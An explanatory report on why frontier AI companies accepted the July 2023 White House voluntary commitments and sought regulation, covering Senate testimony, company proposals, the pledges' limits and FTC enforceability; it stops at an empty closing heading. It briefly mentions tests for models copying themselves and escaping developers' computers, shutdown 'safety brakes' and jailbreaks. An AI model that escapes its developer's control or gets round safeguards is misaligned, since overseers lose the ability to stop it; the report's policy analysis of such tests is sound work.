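# Why Frontier AI Companies Welcomed Voluntary Commitments and Called for Regulation in 2023

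## What happened in 2023, and how can a company's motives be known?

In 2023 the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) asked governments to regulate their industry. On 21 July seven of them also signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test new models before release, to protect them from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. Observers have disagreed ever since about why competing companies would welcome rules on their own work.

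Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the July 2023 commitments target frontier models. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best models already released, though people contested the exact wording. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Most of the signatories kept their weights secret and sold access to their models. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight.

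### The seven companies

Ee and O'Brien count four established technology giants (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) among the July signatories. These companies' market positions differed a good deal.

- OpenAI made ChatGPT, the chatbot that began the public boom, and GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model.
- Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and was building OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software.
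- Google had done much of the research behind chatbots, owned the laboratory Google DeepMind, and was chasing ChatGPT with a chatbot of its own.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sold the chatbot Claude and presented itself as a company devoted to safety.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the weights of its Llama models, and released Llama 2 three days before the signing.
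- Amazon ran the largest cloud-computing business and rented computing power to other developers, but had no chatbot of comparable fame.
- Inflection was about a year old and had already raised $1.3 billion, according to e-Discovery Team's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI* (2023), a lawyer's blog.

### From ChatGPT to the signing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its success led the large technology companies to race to add similar tools to their products, and within a few months it had changed priorities in Washington. Diamond's June 2023 CNN report, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, describes an Oval Office meeting in early April at which an aide had ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song for President Biden. By then senior officials, directed by the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, were meeting about AI two or three times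 a week. They had the government's slow response to social media very much in mind.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden joined them briefly. According to the White House (2023) readout, officials urged the four to model responsible behaviour and put safeguards in place, and the executives agreed to keep talking. The readout contains no mention of written pledges, but Harris said she expected "follow through and follow up in the weeks to come", according to GovCon Wire's *Vice President Kamala Harris, Tech Industry CEOs Meet to Discuss AI Safety*.

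On 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked Congress to regulate the industry. His proposals included licensing the most capable models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

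The public learned in June that pledges were coming. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported on 9 June that Zients had told a podcast about commitments "that we're working on right now". Officials chose a voluntary route partly because they worried that regulation would move too slowly for the technology. The seven companies signed on 21 July, and Biden said at the ceremony that new laws would still have to follow.

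Five days after the signing, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meta, Amazon and Inflection were not founders. On 12 September, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability also made the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple was the last to join, in July 2024, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) announced.

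### Who proposed and wrote the pledges

The proposal seems to have come from the government. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave the fullest account in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He said the White House brought the chief executives in during May 2023 to discuss the need for voluntary commitments and "then worked with them", and the companies came back with a set of pledges in July. Diamond reported that a senior official had given CNN a similar account during the talks, saying the companies would announce commitments "crafted in coordination with the White House". The companies also took some initiative. After the May meeting, they asked for a further session on cybersecurity, which the White House hosted.

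This account rests almost entirely on White House officials, who had a reason to present the pledges as the administration's achievement. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) traced the pledges to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying" without making clear who had lobbied whom. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, attributed the pressure to the government. Still, Zients and the unnamed official described a joint effort weeks before there was any success to take credit for, which counts in favour of their version.

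It is unknown who wrote the first draft or what either side struck out. The Associated Press asked Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, which commitments had been harder to get and where there had been friction. In the published interview, Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming ‘fast’* (2023), she named none and answered that the realities of the market limit how far individual companies can go. Her answer hints at resistance to something. The negotiators may also have narrowed the pledges on privacy. In June, both Bloomberg Law and CNN described the coming pledges as being about privacy as well as security or safety. The final text offers research on protecting privacy and little else on the subject, and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* listed privacy rights among the issues the pledges left out. Another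 possibility is that officials had been speaking loosely in June.

The seven companies made their pledges at the president's request, so the pledges are weaker evidence of what they wanted than volunteered promises would have been. Refusing would have been conspicuous, and Axios noted that the administration was investigating several of them over alleged antitrust or privacy abuses. The requests for regulation are better evidence of what executives wanted, since nobody in the White House had told Altman to propose licences.

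### How to infer a motive

A motive here is a reason without which the company would not have signed, or would have signed something else. A company can have several motives at once. The New York Times reported that the companies wanted both to forestall or shape legislation and to signal that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. Forestalling legislation means regulating oneself to make a stricter law less likely, later or weaker.

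A fact helps to decide between two motives only if one of them makes the fact more likely than the other does. Evidence E favours motive A over motive B by the ratio P(E | A) / P(E | B), the chance of seeing E if A is true divided by the chance of seeing it if B is true. Most of what the companies said on signing day has a ratio near one, so it doesn't help to decide between them. For example, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the commitments an important first step and a model for other governments. A company frightened of AI would say this, and so would a company hoping that Congress would lose interest. Public statements are stronger evidence when they are awkward for the speaker, or when the same person says something different to another audience.

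Private documents are better evidence of motive because their writers have less need to please the public. They include internal emails, position papers sent to legislators, and documents disclosed in lawsuits. American lobbying disclosures are weaker evidence because they show the subjects and the money but usually not which side the lobbyist took. Anonymous briefings fall somewhere in between. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited sources at top AI companies on their cooperation with a new White House effort to test models, and said the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". That comes close to naming forestalling as the motive. But the article concerns a different administration three years later, and the phrase is the reporters' own, so it can't settle what anyone was thinking in July 2023.

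Another approach is to ask what the act cost. Economists call an act a costly signal if it shows a hidden quality because those who lack the quality would find the act too expensive. Experts told the New York Times that the commitments already matched the companies' practice. The reporters added that the companies would want to protect their intellectual property anyway, which covers the promise to secure model weights. In Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023), an official partly answered this objection. Some companies, including OpenAI, already did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to test it. The pledges were meant to bring all the others up to that practice and to push further. If so, signing added almost no expense for companies that already did red-teaming but a real expense for those that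 didn't.

Asking who gained is the most popular way to infer a company's motives, and the easiest to abuse. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, argued in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* that established firms like such arrangements because the rules will suit them and newcomers have no say. Political scientists use the term regulatory capture for regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Menaldo offers a possible motive but doesn't show that the companies acted on it. People often profit from things they did for other reasons, and capture can happen without anyone planning it.

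The best evidence of a company's motives usually comes later, when circumstances change. In July 2023, a company might have promised to test its models because it feared them or only to ward off legislation. Once the threat of legislation passes, only the company that fears its models still has a reason to test them. But later conduct is a poor guide to earlier reasons if the company has also acquired new investors, lost the staff who cared most or learned something about the technology.

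### One request, several motives

On the day of the signing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went beyond the pledges and backed a licensing regime for highly capable models, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023). Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain models, and the government can withdraw that permission.

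Someone who expects a catastrophe has a reason to ask for licensing, because it lets the state stop a dangerous model before release. An incumbent could ask for it to raise rivals' costs, since it gains from a burden that weighs more on competitors than on itself. O'Brien and Miller reported that experts and smaller competitors worried about this, thinking that compliance costs would push small developers out and leave the field to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A company might also want to know what it is allowed to sell, and might hope that a national licence would override state laws on the same matter, which is called federal preemption. Licences could also ease a safety race, in which each developer cuts precautions for fear that a rival will release first, because they would bind the rival too. And a company that wanted to forestall regulation could request a licensing law that it expected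 Congress never to enact, and take the credit for asking.

Smith's request fits all of these. The details of a proposal help somewhat in telling them apart. Any licensing law must define which models it covers, using either a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, or a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, such as helping to design a pathogen. A threshold so high that it covers only the proposer and its two or three nearest rivals would be a poor way to crush start-ups. A low threshold would be more effective for that purpose, but someone who sincerely thought small models were dangerous might also want one. The company's actions when a legislator introduces an actual bill are more informative than its proposal.

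### Whose motives?

A sentence such as "Microsoft wanted regulation" groups together people who may have wanted different things. The chief executive may have personal convictions about the technology, while the policy staff who negotiate the text have the job of keeping the company on good terms with governments and out of legal trouble. The company's position results from these and other pressures, including those from directors, investors and product teams. So an executive's fear can be real and still explain very little about the wording the company accepted.

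The guest lists of 2023 show the division. Four chief executives came in May, but only Amodei returned on 21 July. According to Axios, Microsoft sent Smith that day, OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, Google sent Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, and Meta sent Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom. Biden said, according to the White House transcript of his speech, that most of the leaders from the May meeting were there again, though this was true only of their companies.

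Individuals signed the extinction statement, and it bound no company. It is evidence about the motives of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who signed it, but Nadella and Pichai did not. The July commitments are evidence about the motives of firms, and the comments that accompanied them came largely from people whose job is dealing with governments. The motives of leaders and firms are probably closest at Anthropic and Inflection, young companies whose founders ran them and attended the signing in person. They differ more at Amazon, which sent Adam Selipsky, the head of its cloud division, and at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended neither meeting.

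## What did Sam Altman and the other companies ask governments to do?

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Altman wanted the government to license the most powerful models, while IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Over the next ten weeks, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set out different proposals of their own.

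### Altman's licensing agency

Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. He asked each of them for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave a three-part answer.

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the licence away, and it would enforce safety standards.
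2. The standards would centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One such test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job but that OpenAI would happily recommend people.

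Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), did not include the agency or any other new American regulator. In it, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration is usually the lighter duty, because a developer who registers informs the government but doesn't need its permission. He also suggested that the government convene experts and organisations to write the safety standards and keep them up to date, and he mentioned international oversight.

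At the hearing, Marcus called for a cabinet-level organisation. Senator Lindsey Graham then asked Altman whether he would like an agency that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". When Kennedy later put his question, Altman listed the agency first. Licensing was therefore OpenAI's own request, while Altman's call for an agency was at least partly agreement with a senator. The written request is better evidence of what the company wanted, and it was milder than what Altman supported at the hearing.

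### Which models would need a licence?

Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change over time and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named models that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents. He said startups, individual researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold could operate under "a different framework", which he didn't describe.

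The choice between a computation threshold and a capability threshold matters because Altman wanted licences for developing models as well as for releasing them. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, so a regulator can require a licence in advance. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has tested it, so a regulator using a capability threshold would have to rely on forecasts to require a licence before training.

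Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman answered that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for when AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people across most intellectual work. He said this might take a long time.

One of Altman's examples, a threshold based on persuasion, fits badly with that answer. Earlier in the hearing he had told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' ability to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. If the models of 2023 were persuasive enough to threaten an election, a persuasion threshold might well have covered GPT-4, which a threshold set near AGI would not have. Altman had asked to answer Ossoff in writing and was improvising, so the example may not mean much. But he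 did not settle where the threshold should be, which would determine whether the law would burden OpenAI in the near future.

When Hawley asked about an open letter that had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He still opposed a fixed-length pause because nobody had said what should happen when it ended. He preferred audits and standards that a model must pass before training.

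### Few leaders, and the risk of capture

Senator Cory Booker worried that a handful of corporations would control AI, noting that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Altman agreed that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and saw both benefits and dangers in this. The government would have fewer developers to keep "a careful eye on", he said, but there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice.

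When Booker returned to the subject, Altman asked for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He also said that OpenAI was spreading the technology widely by letting other businesses build products on its models. But those businesses are OpenAI's customers, which isn't what Booker meant by democratising the technology. The argument about oversight is reasonable, since a regulator can inspect five laboratories more thoroughly than five hundred, but it also serves the interests of anyone who expects to run one of the five. Still, Altman made it only in reply to a question, and he didn't ask Congress to limit the number of developers.

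Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman feared that it might slow American companies down and let China overtake them. He also warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus then named regulatory capture as a risk. He described an agency that only appears to act while its requirements keep out "the little players", and said he fully agreed with Altman's warnings.

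The standard objection to Altman's licensing proposal, that it could harm small companies, was already on the record the day he made it, and he had stated part of it himself. That is weak evidence against the view that he hoped nobody would notice the effect on small companies. Whether licensing would have harmed them would have depended on the licence's terms.

Hawley said that agencies had usually ended up under the control of the industries they regulate. He proposed giving anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue the company. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, then said that clearer consumer protection laws would be good.

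Altman had been similarly vague with Graham. OpenAI did not claim protection under Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. But when Graham asked whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. He then agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. He may have been so much more specific about licences because a licence for a future model would impose no burden until someone wanted to build that model, whereas a new right to sue could have brought claims over ChatGPT at once. A simpler explanation is that he had prepared to talk about models and not about liability law.

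### IBM's rules for uses

Montgomery asked Congress for what IBM calls precision regulation, which governs what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. The law would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Companies would have to assess the effects of high-risk systems, including any bias, and disclose how they had tested them. She said the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, took much the same approach.

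Graham asked her whether the country needed an agency, and she replied, "I don't think so." She argued that existing regulators already had authority over AI in their own fields, and that Congress shouldn't delay action on present harms. On licences for AI tools, she said "some of them, potentially, yes". Senator Chris Coons objected that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Under friendlier questioning from Booker, she accepted that the country might need a specialised agency in addition to existing regulators.

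Hirono pointed out that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator can't decide what to do about the model from a list of uses.

IBM's position suited its business. Montgomery described IBM as a company that serves other businesses and has no consumer platform, and IBM had no rival to GPT-4 that a frontier licence would have covered. But she also told Durbin that IBM had been calling for precision regulation for years. That request predates ChatGPT, so it can't have been a response to the political pressure of 2023.

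### Proposals from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even AGI. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and its powers would include inspecting systems, requiring audits and restricting deployment. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

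The three suggested that companies could first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Under this plan, voluntary commitments like those of July were a step towards regulation, though a company that hoped to stop at voluntary commitments could have published the same plan. They also said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies.

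On 25 May, Microsoft published the most detailed plan, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023). It divided the technology into layers and assigned different duties to each.

- For applications, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, he thought that existing law would often be enough if courts and agencies learned how to apply it.
- For highly capable models, he wanted new regulations and licences, preferably from a new agency. He said in a speech that the agency should learn about the testing before a company deploys such a model, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*
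- For infrastructure, Microsoft wanted licences for the data centres that train and run these models, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023).

Smith also proposed separate rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. Developers would have to build in "safety brakes", meaning ways for people to shut the system down. Such AI could run only in licensed data centres, where the operator could stop it if the first brake failed. Smith said that a grid operator could build and license its own facility, anticipating the complaint that the rule could seem written for large cloud companies. He also wanted providers to have to know who their customers are, as banks must. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Microsoft responded to a legislative framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley and repeated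 its requests for safety brakes and customer checks.

The blueprint also supports officials' later statements that the government asked first for the July 2023 commitments. Writing for Microsoft two months before the signing, Smith said that his plan responded in part to the White House's "recent call for commitments from AI companies". In reply, Microsoft pledged to adopt the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and to have experts independent of the product teams red-team its high-risk systems before release.

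Google disagreed with Microsoft and OpenAI about the agency. In its June filing to the US Commerce Department, it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, a position closer to IBM's than to those of the other frontier developers.

### Anthropic's mandatory tests

Dario Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July, four days after the signing. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) mainly asked for a requirement that new models pass safety tests, both during training and before release. He wrote that the July commitments already bound some companies to do this kind of testing, but that legislation could require the tests for all models and forbid the release of any model that failed. He did not ask for a licence or a new agency.

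Amodei's rule would block the release of a model that failed its tests, whereas a developer that has only promised to test a model can release it whatever the result. The rule is in effect product approval. Like a licensing system, it lets the state refuse permission, but it applies to one model at a time and gives nobody the power to shut a company out of the business.

Amodei based his request on a six-month study of biological weapons that Anthropic did with biosecurity experts. They found that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed for an attack, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that models might supply all of it within two or three years. He therefore wanted testing to start with national-security risks, and tests for bias, privacy and loss of control to be added to the same system.

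He also asked the United States to secure its chip supply and protect trained models from theft, which he said would give it enough of a lead to adopt strict rules at home. He wanted it to fund research on measurement too, because the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and he suggested NIST as the overseer. According to the hearing's official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called himself "very agnostic" between creating a new agency and expanding the powers of existing ones, so long as it happened fast. He agreed that there should be a way to recall models that turn out to be unsafe, and that companies should have to report incidents.

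In his testimony, Amodei wrote that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". In May, OpenAI had suggested limiting the growth of capabilities, but only as one possible way to coordinate work on superintelligence. Amodei was willing to accept a possible slowdown to get the tests he wanted within two or three years. A slowdown would have hurt Anthropic less than it might seem, because a law would have slowed its American rivals too.

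The proposals of the four companies with the fullest public positions compare as follows.

| Company | New agency? | Licence? | Tests or audits? | Liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, once others had raised it | Yes, above a capability threshold; registration as an alternative | Tests before release and independent audits | Companies responsible, details left open |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, for highly capable models and some data centres | Testing before deployment, with the agency informed | Existing law for applications |
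| Anthropic | No preference | Not requested | Tests that a model must pass before release, some by outside experts | Not part of the written proposal |
| IBM | No, then perhaps | "Some of them, potentially" | Companies assess their own high-risk systems | Yes, if a company fails to take reasonable care |

These differences suggest that the industry didn't have one agreed plan in the summer of 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI, which were close partners, both wanted licences, but Google, their most direct competitor, didn't want the agency that would have issued them.

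### What each proposal would have left unregulated

Under the terms Altman described to Hirono, a licensing law would have required nothing of OpenAI on the day it passed, because no existing model would have needed a licence. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* noted that it was unclear which models the exemption in OpenAI's May proposal would cover. Altman supported some rules for existing products, such as labels on AI-generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training, but he presented them as separate matters that didn't need a licensing agency.

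Microsoft's plan would have gone further by also covering data centres and critical infrastructure. It would have added little for ordinary applications, where Smith said AI would most affect people's safety and rights. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would have had the same legal protection as before, and would have depended on regulators learning to enforce it.

IBM's rules would have covered the hiring tool, but they would have done much less about a model that is dangerous before anyone puts it to a regulated use. For example, rules about high-risk uses would not have stopped a developer from publishing the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen. Google's approach had a similar gap, because bank and drug regulators have no obvious authority over a general-purpose model.

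Anthropic's tests were aimed at that model, and could in principle also have covered bias and privacy. They would not have affected open-weight models that people had already downloaded, because developers can't recall them. Amodei told the subcommittee that the risks from those were still fairly limited, but that he was worried about larger ones to come. The bigger gap was that many of the tests didn't exist yet. He said that without better ways to measure what a model can do, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

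## What did the July 2023 commitments require, and what did they cost?

The July 2023 commitments placed little burden on the seven companies that made them, partly because much of the text matched existing practice and partly because nobody had the job of checking the rest. This matters to every theory about why the companies made the commitments, because a company needs little reason to accept a small burden.

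### The eight commitments

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is about three pages long. In it the companies promised to:

1. red-team every major new model, using independent experts as well as their own staff, for risks that include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the model's ability to copy itself, and bias
2. work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, partly through a forum that they would create or join
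3. protect unreleased model weights, by limiting which staff can reach them and by watching for insiders who might steal them
4. reward outsiders who find weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes
5. mark AI-generated audio and images, and build tools to check whether their own systems made a particular item
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests
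7. prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about the technology.

Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. An outsider with access to the test results could check the list of red-teaming risks item by item. But the companies only "commit generally" to protecting children and empowering their safety teams. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough assessment of the pledges, questions whether commitments this broad mean anything. The last commitment, on climate change and cancer, barely restrains the companies, which hoped to sell AI for such purposes anyway.

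The promise to mark AI-generated content covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its marking method, and it sets no deadline for developing one. It also excludes text. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers called this exclusion a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text.

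The companies did not promise to act on what their tests found. Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments don't require companies to show the results to senior managers before a release, or to let outside experts test the final version of a model. Safety testing becomes very expensive when it leads a company to delay or cancel a product, which the companies never agreed to do.

### Three limits on the cost

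The commitments that mention particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the companies did not have to run any new tests on anything they were selling on 21 July. Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out that the commitments would also exempt any future model no more capable than GPT-4 and, apparently, specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth.

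The scope of this exemption depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the threshold stayed at GPT-4's level, and the exemption covered fewer new models as the industry passed that level. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the pledge covers only models more powerful than any already released, and a company in third place could keep releasing models outside it indefinitely. The examples suggest a fixed threshold, but the text is ambiguous.

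For the companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold for coverage at each company's own most advanced model instead of the industry frontier. This was stricter for a company behind the leaders, because its next flagship model would now be covered. But the September version was looser in requiring companies to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

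The second limit was on duration. The companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, without specifying whose regulations count. A company could treat a state or European law as ending its pledge, while a critic could answer that only a federal law would do so. Wang and colleagues note that after the change of president, the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

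The third limit was that the commitments had no deadline, audit or penalty. The White House said the companies were making them "immediately", but the text has no date for completing any of them. Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had kept their word, especially on security, where a measure can exist on paper and still be too weak. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that a later White House accord, also voluntary, included an independent external auditor. In 2023 the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the pledges, but Michigan Public reported that there was no exact outline of how the White House could do so.

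### What was new in July 2023?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 50 outside experts had tried to make it misbehave, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI then published a long account of the model's risks. It had therefore already done the kind of red-teaming and reporting that it promised in July. Anthropic had also spent six months studying biological risks with outside specialists. The table compares each commitment with practice at the time of the signing, but only roughly, because nobody surveyed the companies' practices before they signed.

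| Commitment | Practice by July 2023 | What the pledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside experts | A set list of risks, for every major model in scope |
| Sharing information | No standing body for risks from frontier models | Regular exchange between rivals and with governments |
| Securing weights | Companies that sold access already kept weights secret | Programmes against insider theft, perhaps new to the younger labs |
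| Rewards for finding flaws | Several companies paid for reports of ordinary software bugs | Rewards for reports of unsafe model behaviour |
| Marking AI content | Google and Microsoft had announced labels for AI images | Marks for audio, and tools to check an item's origin |
| Public reports | OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 | Reports on every significant new model in scope |
| Research on social risks | The larger companies already had research teams | Nothing measurable |
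| Society's greatest challenges | Companies already built AI for science and medicine | Nothing measurable |

Securing weights was probably the easiest of the expensive-sounding promises, because the companies would have guarded their intellectual property anyway. Fist put the cost of training a frontier system at tens of millions of dollars. The promise also applied only to unreleased weights, so Meta could still publish its own.

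Sharing information with rivals was the newest commitment, but the companies promised only to "work toward" it. The text lists NIST's risk-management framework as an example of the shared standards they might adopt, and Microsoft had already pledged in May to adopt it.

The companies' record over the following year suggests that even the new parts of the commitments could be met with little effort. In July 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the newsletter Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so vaguely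 that a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments list that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might be a precursor. If the two companies did skip the test, either it was expensive enough to matter or nobody with authority thought it worth running. OpenAI reportedly rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, and one employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. That may not have broken the pledge either, since the commitments set no minimum time for testing.

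### Can the government punish a broken promise?

The companies did take on one legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means important enough to affect what the consumer does.

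Soon after the signing, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that Section 5 of the FTC Act made the pledges enforceable. Senior people from each company had publicly affirmed them at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary codes, including the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Kelley Drye thought at least two of the commitments, testing for the listed risks and reporting what models can and can't do, were specific enough to act on immediately. State governments have nearly identical powers to the FTC's. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, agreed in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that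 breaking the commitments could expose a company to enforcement under Section 5.

A case would still be hard to win. The FTC would have to show that a promise about red-teaming, made at a political ceremony, mattered to people choosing a chatbot, and that the company had broken it, which is difficult when the promise is to "work toward" something. The vagueness matters somewhat less because, as Kelley Drye pointed out, the FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives an ordinary person, not by how a contract lawyer would read it. The FTC has also told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

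Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the pledges. More than three years later, no known FTC case is based on them. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) listed its cases over deceptive claims about AI, and none of the companies it named, such as DoNotPay and Rytr, had signed the July commitments.

In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Less than two weeks later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Neither report mentions the 2023 pledges. A group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection laws, alleging that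 it had misled users about its chatbot's safety. Public statements about safety can therefore lead to legal trouble, but a company's advertising and product pages are easier to challenge than its 2023 pledges.

In July 2023, a company's lawyers could reasonably have seen the legal risk as small but real. Careful wording could reduce that risk, so they had a reason to prefer vague promises whatever the chief executive believed.

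### Did the companies keep their promises?

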